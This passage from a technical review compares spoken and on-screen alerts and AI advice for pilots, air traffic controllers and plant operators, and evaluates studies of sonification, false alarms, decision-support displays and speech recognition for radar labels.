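The screens may have slowed participants more than the beeps sped them up. Participants typically took 2.8 seconds to respond to the most urgent warning, which had the most graphics, compared with 1.9 and 1.6 seconds for the two milder warnings. The warnings also differed in content, so the graphics may not explain the whole difference. Still, Jing and colleagues recommend simplifying the graphics, and adding a beep to a cluttered screen would speed up only the first step, noticing the warning.

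Participants knew that nine warnings would come within 20 minutes, and the experimenters had asked them to stay focused. A driver on a long, uneventful journey might gain more from sound, because they would take longer to notice a warning without it. The study included no speech, so it can't show whether "obstacle ahead, brake" would work better than a beep.

### FETA: a voice that redirects the eyes

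The cockpit assistant FETA gives a spoken prompt, such as "check speed", when a pilot goes too long without looking at an instrument, even if the reading is normal. To decide how long a pilot can safely look away, its developers recorded the eye movements of 16 airline pilots during simulated approaches and landings. FETA compares the current pilot's gaze with these recordings.

FETA makes good use of speech by telling pilots where to look. A pilot could miss a visual mark on a neglected instrument, but two spoken words can name the instrument wherever the pilot is looking. The prompts redirected the gaze of the five pilots who tried them. FETA still leaves the pilot to read the instrument and decide whether anything needs correcting.

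If a prompt overlapped with a radio call, the pilot might miss a runway or an altitude in the call while checking a speed that was fine. The developers have considered visual or vibrating alerts instead. Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2018), in *Intelligent cockpit*, proposed using gaze to choose the channel of each notification. A system that tracks the pilot's gaze could display text where the pilot is looking and use voice only when the pilot is looking out of the window.

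FETA's other weakness is false alarms. If the airspeed is steady, a pilot may have good reason to ignore it for a while. Causse and colleagues report that Schwerd and Schulte substantially reduced unnecessary alerts in 2024 by adding flight data to the rule for triggering them. The system could still detect inadequate monitoring. HARVIS, the assistant that advises on abandoning a landing, similarly prompts the pilot only if an instrument has gone unwatched and its reading is abnormal.

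Requiring both conditions delays some prompts, because an assistant that waits for the speed to drift cannot prompt the pilot before the drift begins. The delay hardly matters when the change is slow, but close to the ground the designer has to choose between accepting more unnecessary prompts and giving the necessary ones later.

### Following a process by sound

Sonification runs all the time, so a listener can hear a change developing, whereas an alarm is silent until something crosses a threshold. The familiar example is the pulse oximeter in an operating theatre, which beeps with each heartbeat. The rhythm gives the heart rate, and the pitch falls as the patient's blood oxygen falls. An anaesthetist can follow heart rate and oxygen by ear while looking at the patient.

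The designer has to choose how to turn a measurement into sound. For a drone that has strayed *d* metres from its course, the pitch could be 440 × 2^(*d*/600) hertz, which rises by one semitone every 50 metres. A supervisor who hears the pitch climbing steadily knows that the drone is still drifting and roughly how fast. A beep at 300 metres would indicate only that the drone had strayed that far.

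*Sonification Supports Eyes-Free Respiratory Monitoring and Task Time-Sharing* (Watson and Sanderson, 2004) tested whether anaesthetists could monitor a simulated patient's breathing by ear. With continuous sound, they stayed highly aware of the patient's state and did their other tasks better than when they had to monitor the patient by eye. Their expertise mattered, because people who already know how breathing changes under anaesthesia have less to learn when given an unfamiliar sound than newcomers do.

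Drone supervision is harder because one person may have to follow several vehicles. In *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2009), Donmez, Cummings and Graham had 39 military personnel supervise one or several simulated drones. Some heard a continuous sound that changed as a drone left its course, and others heard separate alerts. Those who heard the continuous sound reacted to deviations 1.9 seconds (19%) sooner, whether they had one drone or several.

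The same sound interfered with alerts that a drone would reach its target late, and people with several drones responded less well to late arrivals. This partly offset the sound's benefit on the other task. In a control room, a sound that tracked the distance between Flight 421 and Flight 27 would also play during every readback, and nobody could tell the sounds apart in a sector with ten such pairs.

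A plain auditory alert can also relieve drone pilots. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the drones' systems. Automatic auditory alerts improved system monitoring and mission completion, while an autopilot improved mission completion and target search. The alerts partly took over watching for faults, so their benefit came from automation as well as from sound. The autopilot's wider benefit suggests that removing a task may help an overloaded supervisor more than moving its warnings to another sense.

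### An armoured vehicle without its map

Sound helps much less with the looking step when it does not indicate where to look. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of announcing an enemy vehicle in a driving and shooting simulator. Participants had either a small map showing the enemy's type and direction, a sound indicating only that an enemy had appeared, or both.

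| Measure | Map alone | Map and sound | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness during freezes (SAGAT) | 73.3 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 19.2 | 18.7 | 21.4 |
| Hit rate | 85.5% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| Time to eliminate the enemy | 18.5 s | 23.1 s | 58.2 s |

Pei and colleagues conclude that sound alone gave lower situation awareness than the two channels together, but sound alone scored highest on both of their awareness questionnaires. They base the conclusion on shooting results, eye measurements, and the reasoning that wider eyes and larger pupils indicate greater mental load. Some of the eye measurements are doubtful. The paper reports a "blink frequency" of about 60 hertz in every condition, which would mean 60 blinks a second and looks more like the frame rate of a camera.

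People without the map took two to three times as long to eliminate the enemy, presumably because they had to search for a target that the others could locate at a glance. This shows the value of a map rather than a weakness of hearing. A voice saying "tank, left" might have removed much of the delay.

The high SAGAT score for sound alone could have a similar explanation, since SAGAT scores depend on memory and people without a map have more reason to remember what they have seen. Their gaze data support this. They spent only 1% of their gaze on the part of the screen where the map had been, and slightly more on the main view and the instruments. But the study had only 30 participants across 14 conditions, and the paper gives no test results for the comparison of channels, so the differences in awareness may be due to chance.

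### Sounds that people do not hear

Masking happens when one sound makes another inaudible or unintelligible. It is most likely when the two sounds share frequencies, so a tone can remain audible over engine noise that would mask speech. Turning up the volume works only up to a point. Kearney and colleagues warn that an alert loud enough to overcome the background can startle controllers, which slows their decisions.

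People can also miss audible sounds, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. It tends to occur when a demanding visual task takes up most of a person's attention. Dehais (2015) described a test in real flight with six pilots, 500 auditory alarms, and periods of low and high workload. The pilots missed between 5 and 20 alarms, or 1% to 4% if each pilot was presented with all 500. That share is small for routine alerts but worrying for an alarm that sounds once in a career.

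These pilots knew that alarms were coming and heard them repeatedly. An unexpected alarm might be easier to miss because the operator is unprepared, or harder to miss because it is unusual. Either way, a single sound is least dependable when the operator is busiest, which is also when it is most needed to supplement vision.

A designer can reduce the risk by repeating an urgent alert until someone acknowledges it, and by leaving a mark on the screen. The spoken alert at Überlingen did neither. But a voice that keeps saying "conflict" while the controller is solving the conflict interferes with the radio call that would end it, so once the controller has responded, the mark alone is enough.

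### Alarms that people stop believing

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. It detects 99% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the safe pairs. The controller gets about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about as many false alarms as true ones.

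Controllers who learn that ten alarms out of eleven turn out to be nothing may reasonably finish the current radio call before looking, and may be tempted to silence the sound without looking at all. Kearney and colleagues warn that the identical beeps in the Irish system might lead controllers to silence the alarm and leave the conflict unresolved. They also cite US accident investigators, who found that most of the collisions and crashes into terrain linked to earlier safety recommendations happened where controllers had conflict or low-altitude alerts available. The alerts did not ensure that pilots were warned in time.

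Using a different spoken word for each danger could limit the harm from false alarms. If three dangers share one sound, false alarms about restricted airspace weaken the response to conflicts too. With separate words, a controller can learn that "airspace" warnings are often wrong and "conflict" warnings are usually right. None of the experiments here lasted long enough to show whether people actually learn to trust the two warnings differently.

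False alarms are also more disruptive in speech than on a screen. A controller can glance at an unnecessary mark beside Flight 421 and keep listening to a pilot, but an unnecessary spoken "conflict" may cover part of the pilot's readback. A designer could therefore let the screen show possible conflicts early, while many are still likely to resolve themselves, and set a stricter threshold for the voice. If that threshold removed 95 of the 100 false alarms in the example above and one of the 10 true ones, the controller would hear 14 spoken alarms, nine of them real, and the screen would still mark the conflict the voice missed.

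## AI advice at fixed workstations in air traffic control and process plants

Most advice stays on the screen when a system shows possible conflicts on the display and uses voice only for the most likely ones. Designers of AI tools for air traffic controllers have largely made the same choice, and controllers' working conditions seem to support it. Unlike pilots about to land, controllers are already looking at the display where the problem appears. They are also busy listening and talking on the radio, and much of the advice is about the geometry of aircraft tracks. But controllers have worked with silent displays and a radio for decades, so the choice could partly be habit.

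### What a drawing adds to "right twenty degrees"

The argument from geometry is the easiest to check. Flight 421 is heading east (090), so the advised turn would put it on heading 110, which is only one of many safe headings. Because Flight 421 and Flight 27 fly at the same speed on tracks that cross at a right angle, the unsafe headings for Flight 421 are those within 2 × arcsin(5/*d*) degrees of 090, where *d* is the distance between them in nautical miles and 5 is the minimum separation.

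| Minutes after the advice | Distance between the aircraft | Headings that would break the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6 nautical miles | 080 to 100 |
| 1 | 45.3 nautical miles | 077 to 103 |
| 2 | 33.9 nautical miles | 073 to 107 |
| 2.5 | 28.3 nautical miles | 070 to 110 |

A display that shades the unsafe headings shows the controller that the advised turn has a margin of ten degrees at first and none after two and a half minutes. It also shows that a left turn of 20 degrees would keep these two aircraft apart. A voice could read out the two limits, but it would have to keep updating them, and a third aircraft would add another band of unsafe headings.

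Geometry is therefore a good reason to show the material for checking advice on a screen, but a weaker reason to show the instruction itself there. An instruction such as "right twenty degrees" is short, and the controller has to say it to the pilot anyway.

### Finding a gap in the radio traffic

A synthetic voice would clash with the radio more often on a busy frequency than on a quiet one. In this example, each exchange between a controller and a pilot lasts 10 seconds, including the readback, and exchanges start at random. The silent gaps between them average 10 seconds in a busy sector and 110 seconds in a quiet one. The table gives the chance that some of the spoken advice overlaps with a radio exchange.

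| Spoken advice | Busy, voice starts at once | Busy, voice waits for silence | Quiet, voice starts at once | Quiet, voice waits for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence (5.6 s) | 71% | 43% | 13% | 5% |
| Short cue (2 s) | 59% | 18% | 10% | 2% |

Waiting for a gap in radio traffic helps, but the tool cannot predict when the next pilot will call. Controllers start many of the exchanges themselves and could wait until the voice finished, but this would delay an instruction to another aircraft. In many sectors, spoken advice would also compete with conversation between two controllers, an executive who talks to the pilots and a planner who coordinates with neighbouring sectors.

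Based on these illustrative figures, radio traffic seems to be a strong reason to avoid full spoken sentences in a busy sector. It hardly justifies ruling out a two-second cue, or speech on a quiet night shift.

### Interrupting trainee controllers by eye and by ear

Controllers are already looking at a display, which can be a disadvantage as well as an advantage of presenting AI advice on screen. Multiple resource theory predicts that extra visual work will interfere with the visual work they are doing. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, tested this prediction in two experiments with young men who had just graduated in air traffic control in China.

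In the first experiment, 44 graduates used a mouse to guide five simulated aircraft to a landing. For half of them, a phone rang as the third aircraft lined up to land. The caller asked them to pass on a message about rescheduling an experiment, which took about 15 seconds. The others guided all five aircraft without a break. Everyone then rated their own awareness with SART, which combines three ratings made on a 100-millimetre line:

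awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

The interrupted group averaged 73.2 and the uninterrupted group 86.4, a significant difference. But the formula subtracts demand on attention from the awareness score. If the phone call only raised people's ratings of that demand by 13 millimetres, their score would fall by 13 points even though they understood the traffic equally well. The result could therefore reflect extra workload as much as lost awareness.

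The second experiment had 80 graduates in four groups, one for each combination of a visual or auditory ongoing task with a visual or auditory interruption. The auditory ongoing task was a simulated radio exchange with a student pilot. Situation awareness fell further when the interruption used the same sense as the ongoing task. It also fell further with visual interruptions than with auditory ones, and further when the ongoing task was visual. Together, these results imply that a visual interruption of a visual task was the worst of the four combinations.

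This apparent evidence against putting advice on the screen applies to some screens more than others. Zhou and colleagues define an interruption as an event that breaks the continuity of a task and demands an immediate response. A window that covers part of the radar picture until the controller clicks on it fits that definition. The words "right 20°" beside Flight 421 fit it less well, because they are part of the job the controller is already doing and can wait a minute. The experiment also gave each person one kind of ongoing task, whereas a working controller watches traffic and talks to pilots at the same time. The results broadly agree with the interference calculation for Flight 421, in which speech has the advantage only until a pilot calls.

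An interruption does less harm if people know what is coming. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, one group of students could see whether each waiting side task was visual, auditory or tactile, how urgent it was, and how long they had left to start it. This group missed or delayed 15 handoffs of aircraft between sectors in total, compared with 38 in a group without this information. Both groups did the side tasks about equally well. Students who could get the information put off less urgent visual tasks for 22 seconds on average, and auditory ones for 16, which let them finish more of their traffic work first. A small "2 min" beside Flight 421, showing how long the advised turn will remain safe, might similarly help a controller decide to finish a readback before looking at the advice.

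### The spoken design that DLR dropped

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) considered a spoken interface for its "digital controller" but dropped it before testing. The digital controller instructs some aircraft by itself and requests help from a human controller in the same sector when needed. DLR had earlier found in simulations that one person with enough assistance tools could do the work of both executive and planner with traffic at up to 80% of a sector's declared capacity. However, the many tools added to that person's workload, which led DLR to the idea of a digital colleague.

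In *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues presented three designs to ten air traffic management experts at a workshop. The first was a list of flight strips (short text entries for each aircraft) with buttons to accept or decline the digital controller's plans. The second was a separate display with a copy of the radar picture, a brief explanation and buttons. In the third, the human and digital controllers mainly talked to each other, with the separate display as a backup. After the workshop, the researchers stopped work on the spoken design because they concluded that the sounds would disturb a controller's concentration.

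The concern is reasonable for a busy radio frequency, but nobody measured the disturbance. The workshop was also a poor way to tell whether the experts' concern came from good reasons or from habit, because they were comparing an unfamiliar interface with workstations they knew.

Four controllers and six experts then tried prototypes of the other two designs. They looked at a still image of traffic, heard a tone, dealt with a request from the digital controller, and looked back at the image to find what had changed. The requests were about a conflict, an emergency and a more direct route.

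| | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Average number of gaze changes between displays | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Time to deal with the request | 19.6 s | 18.9 s |
| Changes noticed | 67% | 63% |
| Time to notice a change | 13.7 s | 13.6 s |

Böhm and colleagues take the smaller number of gaze changes as a sign that people understood the separate display better. Another explanation is that the separate display had its own copy of the radar picture, so people had less reason to look back at the main display. With live traffic, looking at the main display less often could make them slower to notice a new problem there.

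Neither design was clearly better for noticing changes. With the separate display, people noticed more changes in the emergency (63% versus 44%) but fewer in the conflict (88% versus 100%) and the route request (38% versus 56%). These percentages are consistent with groups of eight and nine people, so each gap amounts to one or two people.

Both prototypes sat to the right of the main display, so they provide little evidence about where to put the messages. The recommendation to put them on the main display comes from participants' comments. Participants also said that a tone helped direct their attention, but that a speech-only interface would not fit alongside their existing work.

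None of the studies in this section gave controllers the same AI advice by voice and by screen. A fair trial would use the same words and timing for both, while pilots call on the radio. It would let controllers replay the voice advice, since they can reread text, and would include some bad advice to test whether controllers check it.

### Two ways to draw the same conflict

Screens can differ from one another as well as from speech. At Delft University of Technology, Lyu, Borst and colleagues (2025) compared two displays for solving conflicts in *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* The Solution Space Diagram shows the combinations of heading and speed that would cause a conflict, much like the bands of unsafe headings calculated above for Flight 421. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS) instead marks zones that a proposed route must avoid.

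People responded sooner, gave fewer commands and left smaller safety margins with HIPS than with the Solution Space Diagram, especially in light traffic. Their actions varied more with the Solution Space Diagram, but they rated it higher. The researchers suggest that performance in heavy traffic may depend more on whether people can change their approach than on any particular visual element.

If the controller turned Flight 421 by 12 degrees instead of 20, the shorter detour would save fuel. But the aircraft would pass 5.9 nautical miles from Flight 27 instead of 9.8, leaving less room for a slow turn or a late readback.

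DLR's preference for the separate display rests mostly on ratings and comments. This also weakens the DLR results, because in the Delft experiment people did not prefer the display they used faster.

### Heat maps that show the alternatives

A display can also show why the tool recommends one solution over others. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested such explanations at ENAC, a French school for controllers and pilots. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students close to finishing their training.

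The tool solved conflicts with a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of routes, keeps mostly the better ones, and repeatedly alters and combines them. It scored each set by how long any conflicts lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many changes of direction they needed. A plain display showed only the best-scoring solution, with the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other display showed a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored, with routes in green if they kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and in red if they brought them closer.

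| Measure | Heat map compared with the plain display |
|---|---|
| Workload estimated from brain activity | Lower (p = 0.034) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) |
| Acceptance estimated from brain activity | No significant difference (p = 0.07) |
| Expected effect on their own work | No significant difference (p = 0.62) |

The workload estimate compares slow brain waves at the front of the head with faster ones towards the back. The choice of display accounted for about a fifth of the variation in this estimate within individuals, but less than 2% of the total variation, because people differed so much. Each person's results for a display came from a single scenario after a warm-up.

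Lower workload could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to understand, or that participants checked it less carefully. The results include no measure of how well participants solved the conflicts or whether they would have caught a bad solution, so either explanation is possible.

In interviews, students generally preferred the heat map, but the experts favoured the plain display. They worried that the map would clutter the screen, hide important information and hold their attention for too long. Participants saw more use for heat maps in training and planning than in live control, and thought AI support would help little with simple conflicts between two aircraft, such as Flight 421 and Flight 27. Both groups wanted to be able to call up the tools when needed. For a controller with a few minutes, the display could show "right 20°" first and the shaded headings only on request.

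Li, Li and Lyu (2025) studied digital towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras and displays. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, they report that keeping warnings on the screen continuously weakened people's awareness of the warnings but helped them anticipate what would happen next.

### CODA: five seconds to object

CODA, an adaptive assistant for en route control, handles routine work such as preparing a change of transponder code or assigning a standard arrival route. Its designers exclude anything that affects separation, so it would not advise the turn for Flight 421. CODA has three modes, described in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026). In Manual, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong,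 it announces that it is taking a task and goes ahead unless the controller objects.

The choice of mode depends on the traffic, the number of pending tasks and an estimate of the controller's mental state. CODA rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

score = (weight for now × current rating) + (weight for later × predicted rating)

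The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 2.5. The highest of the three scores must stay above a threshold for a set time before CODA becomes more active. Without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, CODA cannot enter Proactive-Strong.

The researchers developed the interface in three workshops with eight experienced instructors, three student controllers and two engineering students. In the prototype of Proactive-Strong, controllers had five seconds to object. Controllers in the last workshop called this "much too short" and asked for 10 or 15 seconds. A single 10-second radio exchange could use up all five seconds, and a spoken announcement as long as the advice about Flight 421 would still be playing when they ran out. Controllers also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it.

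The prototype used a separate display, but Veyrié and colleagues describe this as a compromise for research. They would rather put the most important cues on or near the radar display and flight strips. One suggestion from the workshops was to put a CODA symbol beside any value the assistant had changed. They also see a risk that integrating the cues too closely might leave controllers unable to tell CODA's suggestions from the rest of the system's information. These design requirements are based on the opinions of a small group, and the paper does not measure their effect on performance.

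### Mallard: showing the plan and hiding the reasons

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sparser display for Mallard, an AI agent that plans how to keep aircraft apart. Mallard is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided lanes. The lanes on either side of a route are 7 nautical miles apart, and aircraft stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so they are always at least 5 nautical miles from aircraft in the opposite lane. Before proposing an instruction, Mallard simulates the traffic up to an hour ahead, varying the wind and pilots' reactions. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed.

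During live control, the proposed display would show the planned tracks, the points where aircraft need an instruction, the instructions ready for review, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions. It would show Mallard's reasons only if the controller asked for them. Trainees and instructors would get a more detailed view where they could replay how Mallard solved each conflict. This is close to what the experts at ENAC wanted, but Kent and colleagues have only built prototypes of both views and have not evaluated them with controllers.

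Mallard's instructions often depend on a condition, such as "turn left when lateral separation exceeds 5 nautical miles". A display can mark where the turn is due on the planned track, so the controller does not have to remember the condition. Fixed lanes make some advice easier to speak, because "left lane" is simpler than a heading, but the controller would still need to see the other tracks to check that advice.

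Radio affects the content of the advice even when the advice is not spoken. Kent and colleagues note that some planning methods produce routes that are hard to express in standard radio phrases or that require many tiny corrections. Mallard avoids these problems by using the same kinds of instruction that controllers give.

### Chemical plant operators with an on-screen adviser

Like air traffic controllers, plant operators see most problems on a screen, but they don't usually get calls throughout the shift as controllers do from pilots. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant and dealt with faults such as a failing nitrogen supply. Everyone had written procedures on the screen. One group also had a box in which an AI system named the likely cause, listed the steps to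 take and gave exact control settings. A button in the box blinked whenever the advice changed.

| Measure | With AI advice compared with procedures alone |
|---|---|
| Reaction and recovery times | Shorter |
| Accuracy of control actions | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower |
| Overall performance rating | Lower |
| Final outcome for the plant | About the same |

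Abbas and colleagues list better situation awareness as a benefit in the abstract, but say in the results section that it was lower with AI advice. They report no significance tests for these differences, and the stated group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48 instead of 47. They also cite an earlier experiment on a support system for nuclear plants, in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide. That result makes the faster responses more believable but does not resolve the contradiction about awareness.

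Eye-tracking data may explain why people acted faster while knowing less. During critical alarms, the group with AI advice looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. Some people followed the AI alone, while others compared its advice with the procedures. Displaying advice on the same screens as plant data therefore does not ensure that operators check it, and a box of ready-made settings may draw their eyes away from the readings they need.

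A spoken suggestion might leave the operator's eyes free for those readings, but this experiment included no speech. Speech might be least useful in an emergency like the hardest scenario, when a plant operator could have as much to listen to as an air traffic controller. As alarms piled up in that scenario, operators had to contact a supervisor and keep the reactor's temperature under control while a field operator worked on the fault.

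## Speaking to the system: speech recognition as input

A controller who accepts the advice to turn Flight 421 has to tell the pilot and, at many workstations, also enter the new heading in the aircraft's label with a mouse. Speech recognition and understanding software, which turns speech into words and then into commands a system can use, could enter the heading instead.

Some of this software transcribes the radio call and fills in the label from it, which adds no speaking because the controller was going to make the call anyway. Other software takes commands addressed to the machine. A controller might say "show safe headings for four two one" or ask an assistant built on a language model a question, and a pilot might say "flaps thirty". Controllers and pilots have to fit these extra words between radio calls. Most of the evidence concerns software that fills in labels.

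Filled-in labels also help the advisory tool. If the controller turns Flight 421 left instead of right and nobody enters the change, a conflict tool has no record of it until radar shows the turn. *Increasing ATM Efficiency with Assistant Based Speech Recognition* (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2017) reports that speech recognition helped an arrival manager, which plans the order of landings, adapt faster when controllers departed from its plan.

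### From a radio call to the label

Ohneiser describes how DLR's software processes a controller's radio call such as "Flight four two one, turn right heading one one zero, descend flight level three three zero."

The audio starts when the controller presses the switch to transmit and ends when the controller releases it. A speech recogniser, trained on general English and on air traffic control recordings, converts the audio into words. Another program extracts the callsign and the commands, such as a right turn to heading 110 and a descent to flight level 330. Because people depart from the standard phrases, spotting keywords is not enough. A pilot told to "descend four thousand feet" may read back "going down four thousand", and the software has to interpret both the same way.

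The software also uses a list of the aircraft in the area. If the recogniser outputs "Flight four two seven" and that flight isn't on the list, the software picks the closest callsign. That could go wrong in the running example, since "four two seven" is one word away from both "four two one" and "two seven". When two callsigns are equally close, leaving the callsign blank is safer.

A plausibility check then compares the commands with the traffic and with each other. For example, the recogniser might turn "three three zero" into "three five zero" in an instruction to descend. If Flight 421 is at flight level 350, the check can discard the command, because an aircraft can't descend to the level it is at. If Flight 421 is at flight level 370, the check misses the error, because a descent to 350 is plausible. In a trial with six controllers and off-the-shelf recognition software, the check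 cut the share of wrong commands shown to controllers from about 20% to about 5%.

The remaining values appear in the aircraft's label in a different colour. The controller can accept them with a click, reject them, or correct them from a menu. In DLR's more recent prototypes, the software accepts them if the controller does nothing for ten seconds.

### How much damage one wrong word does

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

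word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person actually said. This treats every word as equally important, so DLR and its partners also count commands:

recognition rate = correct commands / commands given

error rate = wrong commands / commands given

rejection rate = commands with no result / commands given

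A command is correct only if every part of it is right, including the callsign. The three rates can add up to more than 100% because the software sometimes outputs a command that nobody gave.

The call to Flight 421 has 16 words and two commands. The table shows what different mistakes would do to the scores.

| Mistake | Word error rate | Recognition rate | Error rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
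| Leaves out "turn" | 6.3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Three five zero" for "three three zero" | 6.3% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Assigns the call to Flight 27 after one wrong digit | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Leaves out "three three zero" | 18.8% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The mistake with the highest word error rate is one of the less harmful ones because it leaves an empty cell, which the controller is more likely to notice than a believable wrong number.

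Software can often recognise a command even when a word is transcribed wrongly. If a recogniser got 3.1% of words wrong at random, it would transcribe an eight-word command correctly only about 78% of the time. In a DLR trial with that word error rate, the software recognised 92% of commands, presumably because some words don't matter and many callsigns can be corrected using the list of aircraft. For recordings from Prague and Vienna, Ohneiser reports that the software recognised 96.5% of commands with a word error rate of 2.3%, and 98.8% when it had the exact words, so about a third of the failures came from interpreting the words rather than transcribing them.

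### Mouse and speech at Düsseldorf

Helmke and colleagues tested label filling in 2015 with four German and four Austrian controllers, who guided simulated arrivals at Düsseldorf. In some runs, the controllers entered every instruction with a mouse, and in others, the software made the entries and they used the mouse to confirm or correct them. Each controller worked the whole approach for an hour, with about 35 arrivals, and the final approach for 45 minutes, with 60 arrivals an hour, which exceeds the legal limit for a single runway.

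Speech recognition reduced controllers' workload. They spent about 10% of their time on entries instead of 30%. They were also about twice as fast at a secondary task, sorting playing cards and naming the missing ones, and their NASA-TLX scores were 20% lower.

The effects on traffic were less clear:

| Measure | Whole approach, mouse | Whole approach, speech and mouse | Final approach, mouse | Final approach, speech and mouse |
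|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landings per hour (heavy aircraft count as 1.6) | 34.4 | 35.2 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| Distance flown (nautical miles) | 77.3 | 72.3 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| Flight time beyond the earliest possible | 253 s | 175 s | 340 s | 322 s |
| Instructions missing from labels | 12.1% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |

The best-known result is a saving of 77 seconds per flight over the whole approach. Helmke and colleagues estimated the fuel saved by multiplying this time by the fuel consumption of an Airbus A320 in level flight. This gave 57 litres per flight, or about 10 million litres a year for an airport with 500 arrivals a day.

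Two controllers account for most of the 77 seconds. One saved 320 seconds per flight with speech recognition and the other saved 204, while the remaining six saved an average of 16. These two did their mouse run early in the trial and their speech run later, so practice may have contributed. With the two kinds of traffic combined, all four measures improved significantly, but the researchers tested only for improvement. Only the reduction in missing entries would remain significant under a two-sided test, which also allows for speech having made things worse.

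The benefit also depends on how much controllers have to enter. In these runs they had to enter every instruction, but Ohneiser notes that rules do not yet require this. A centre that requires fewer entries would save less work with speech recognition.

### Filling in labels at Vienna

Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, also compared work with and without speech recognition, using 12 Austrian controllers and simulated arrivals at Vienna. Each controller did four 35-minute runs, two of them with speech recognition. The software recognised 92.5% of the commands that belonged in labels, got 2.4% wrong and produced no output for most of the rest.

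Labels were more accurate with speech recognition, even after controllers had made their corrections. According to Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, 219 of about 6,400 commands (3.4%) stayed wrong or missing with speech recognition, compared with 617 of 6,320 with the mouse alone. The paper reports the mouse-only rate as 11.6%, but the counts give 9.8%. At the pace of these runs, that is one wrong or missing command about every four minutes with speech recognition and every 80 seconds without it.

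Workload on the NASA-TLX also fell (p = 0.043), and controllers completed more of a secondary task in which they had to name the colour of printed words. Practice also had a large effect. In medium traffic, controllers' ratings of how hard they had to work improved by about 2 points out of 10 from the first run to the second. After correcting for practice, the researchers found that speech recognition improved these ratings by 0.9 points.

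Helmke and Ohneiser (2024), who reprint the study in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, report that clicking time fell by a factor of more than 30. Ohneiser's thesis puts the saving at a little over a third once the time to check the software's entries is included. Checking may therefore take up much of the time that controllers no longer spend clicking.

### Entries that nobody checks

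In the Vienna runs, controllers fixed only about half of the entries that the software had missed or got wrong. The published counts don't separate empty cells from wrong values, so it is unclear how many of the 219 remaining failures could have misled someone. A wrong level in a label can also cause a conflict tool to check for other traffic at the wrong altitude.

Automatic acceptance makes it easy to skip the check. In early trials at Düsseldorf, the software discarded any entry that the controller had not confirmed within 20 seconds. Most controllers wanted unconfirmed entries to be accepted because errors were so rare, and the main trial adopted this approach. As the software becomes more accurate, it seems more reasonable to stop checking, which is how automation bias tends to develop.

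Ohneiser argues that a 90% recognition rate is already useful because it saves controllers work in nine cases out of ten and leaves them with about the same work as before in the tenth. But controllers don't know in advance which cases will fail. They can spot an empty cell at a glance, whereas to find a wrong value they have to compare every entry with what they said.

The readback gives controllers a good opportunity to catch a recognition error. If the label shows "350" while the pilot repeats "three three zero", the controller can see the wrong value while hearing the correct one. The ten seconds before automatic acceptance may cover most of a readback, but the controller has to be looking at that label, rather than at the next aircraft, to notice the mismatch.

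An eye tracker could replace the confirming click. In a prototype that two controllers tried, the software highlighted an entry more strongly the longer the controller went without looking at it, and could eventually discard the entry. This would catch entries that nobody had seen, though a controller can look at a number without checking it.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues identified eight hazards in label filling and a related system that highlights callsigns, including a delayed entry, a wrong command, and a command shown for the wrong aircraft. Three controllers, together with designers and safety specialists, judged that none would significantly affect safety, because controllers already have monitoring aids to catch such mistakes. The resulting requirements included a recognition rate above 85% and an error rate below 2.5%. The Vienna system's error rate was 2.4%, just within the limit,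 but was 2.8% when the count included commands that don't appear in labels.

### TriControl: looking, swiping and speaking

Ohneiser's thesis brings together 16 campaigns with more than 200 participants. Its main results include input that was up to 15% faster with a workstation called TriControl and, in separate trials of label filling, half as many entry errors. Some campaigns did not use speech recognition. More than 70 of the participants were pilots, mostly American general aviation pilots who tested things such as weather displays and a vibrating bracelet.

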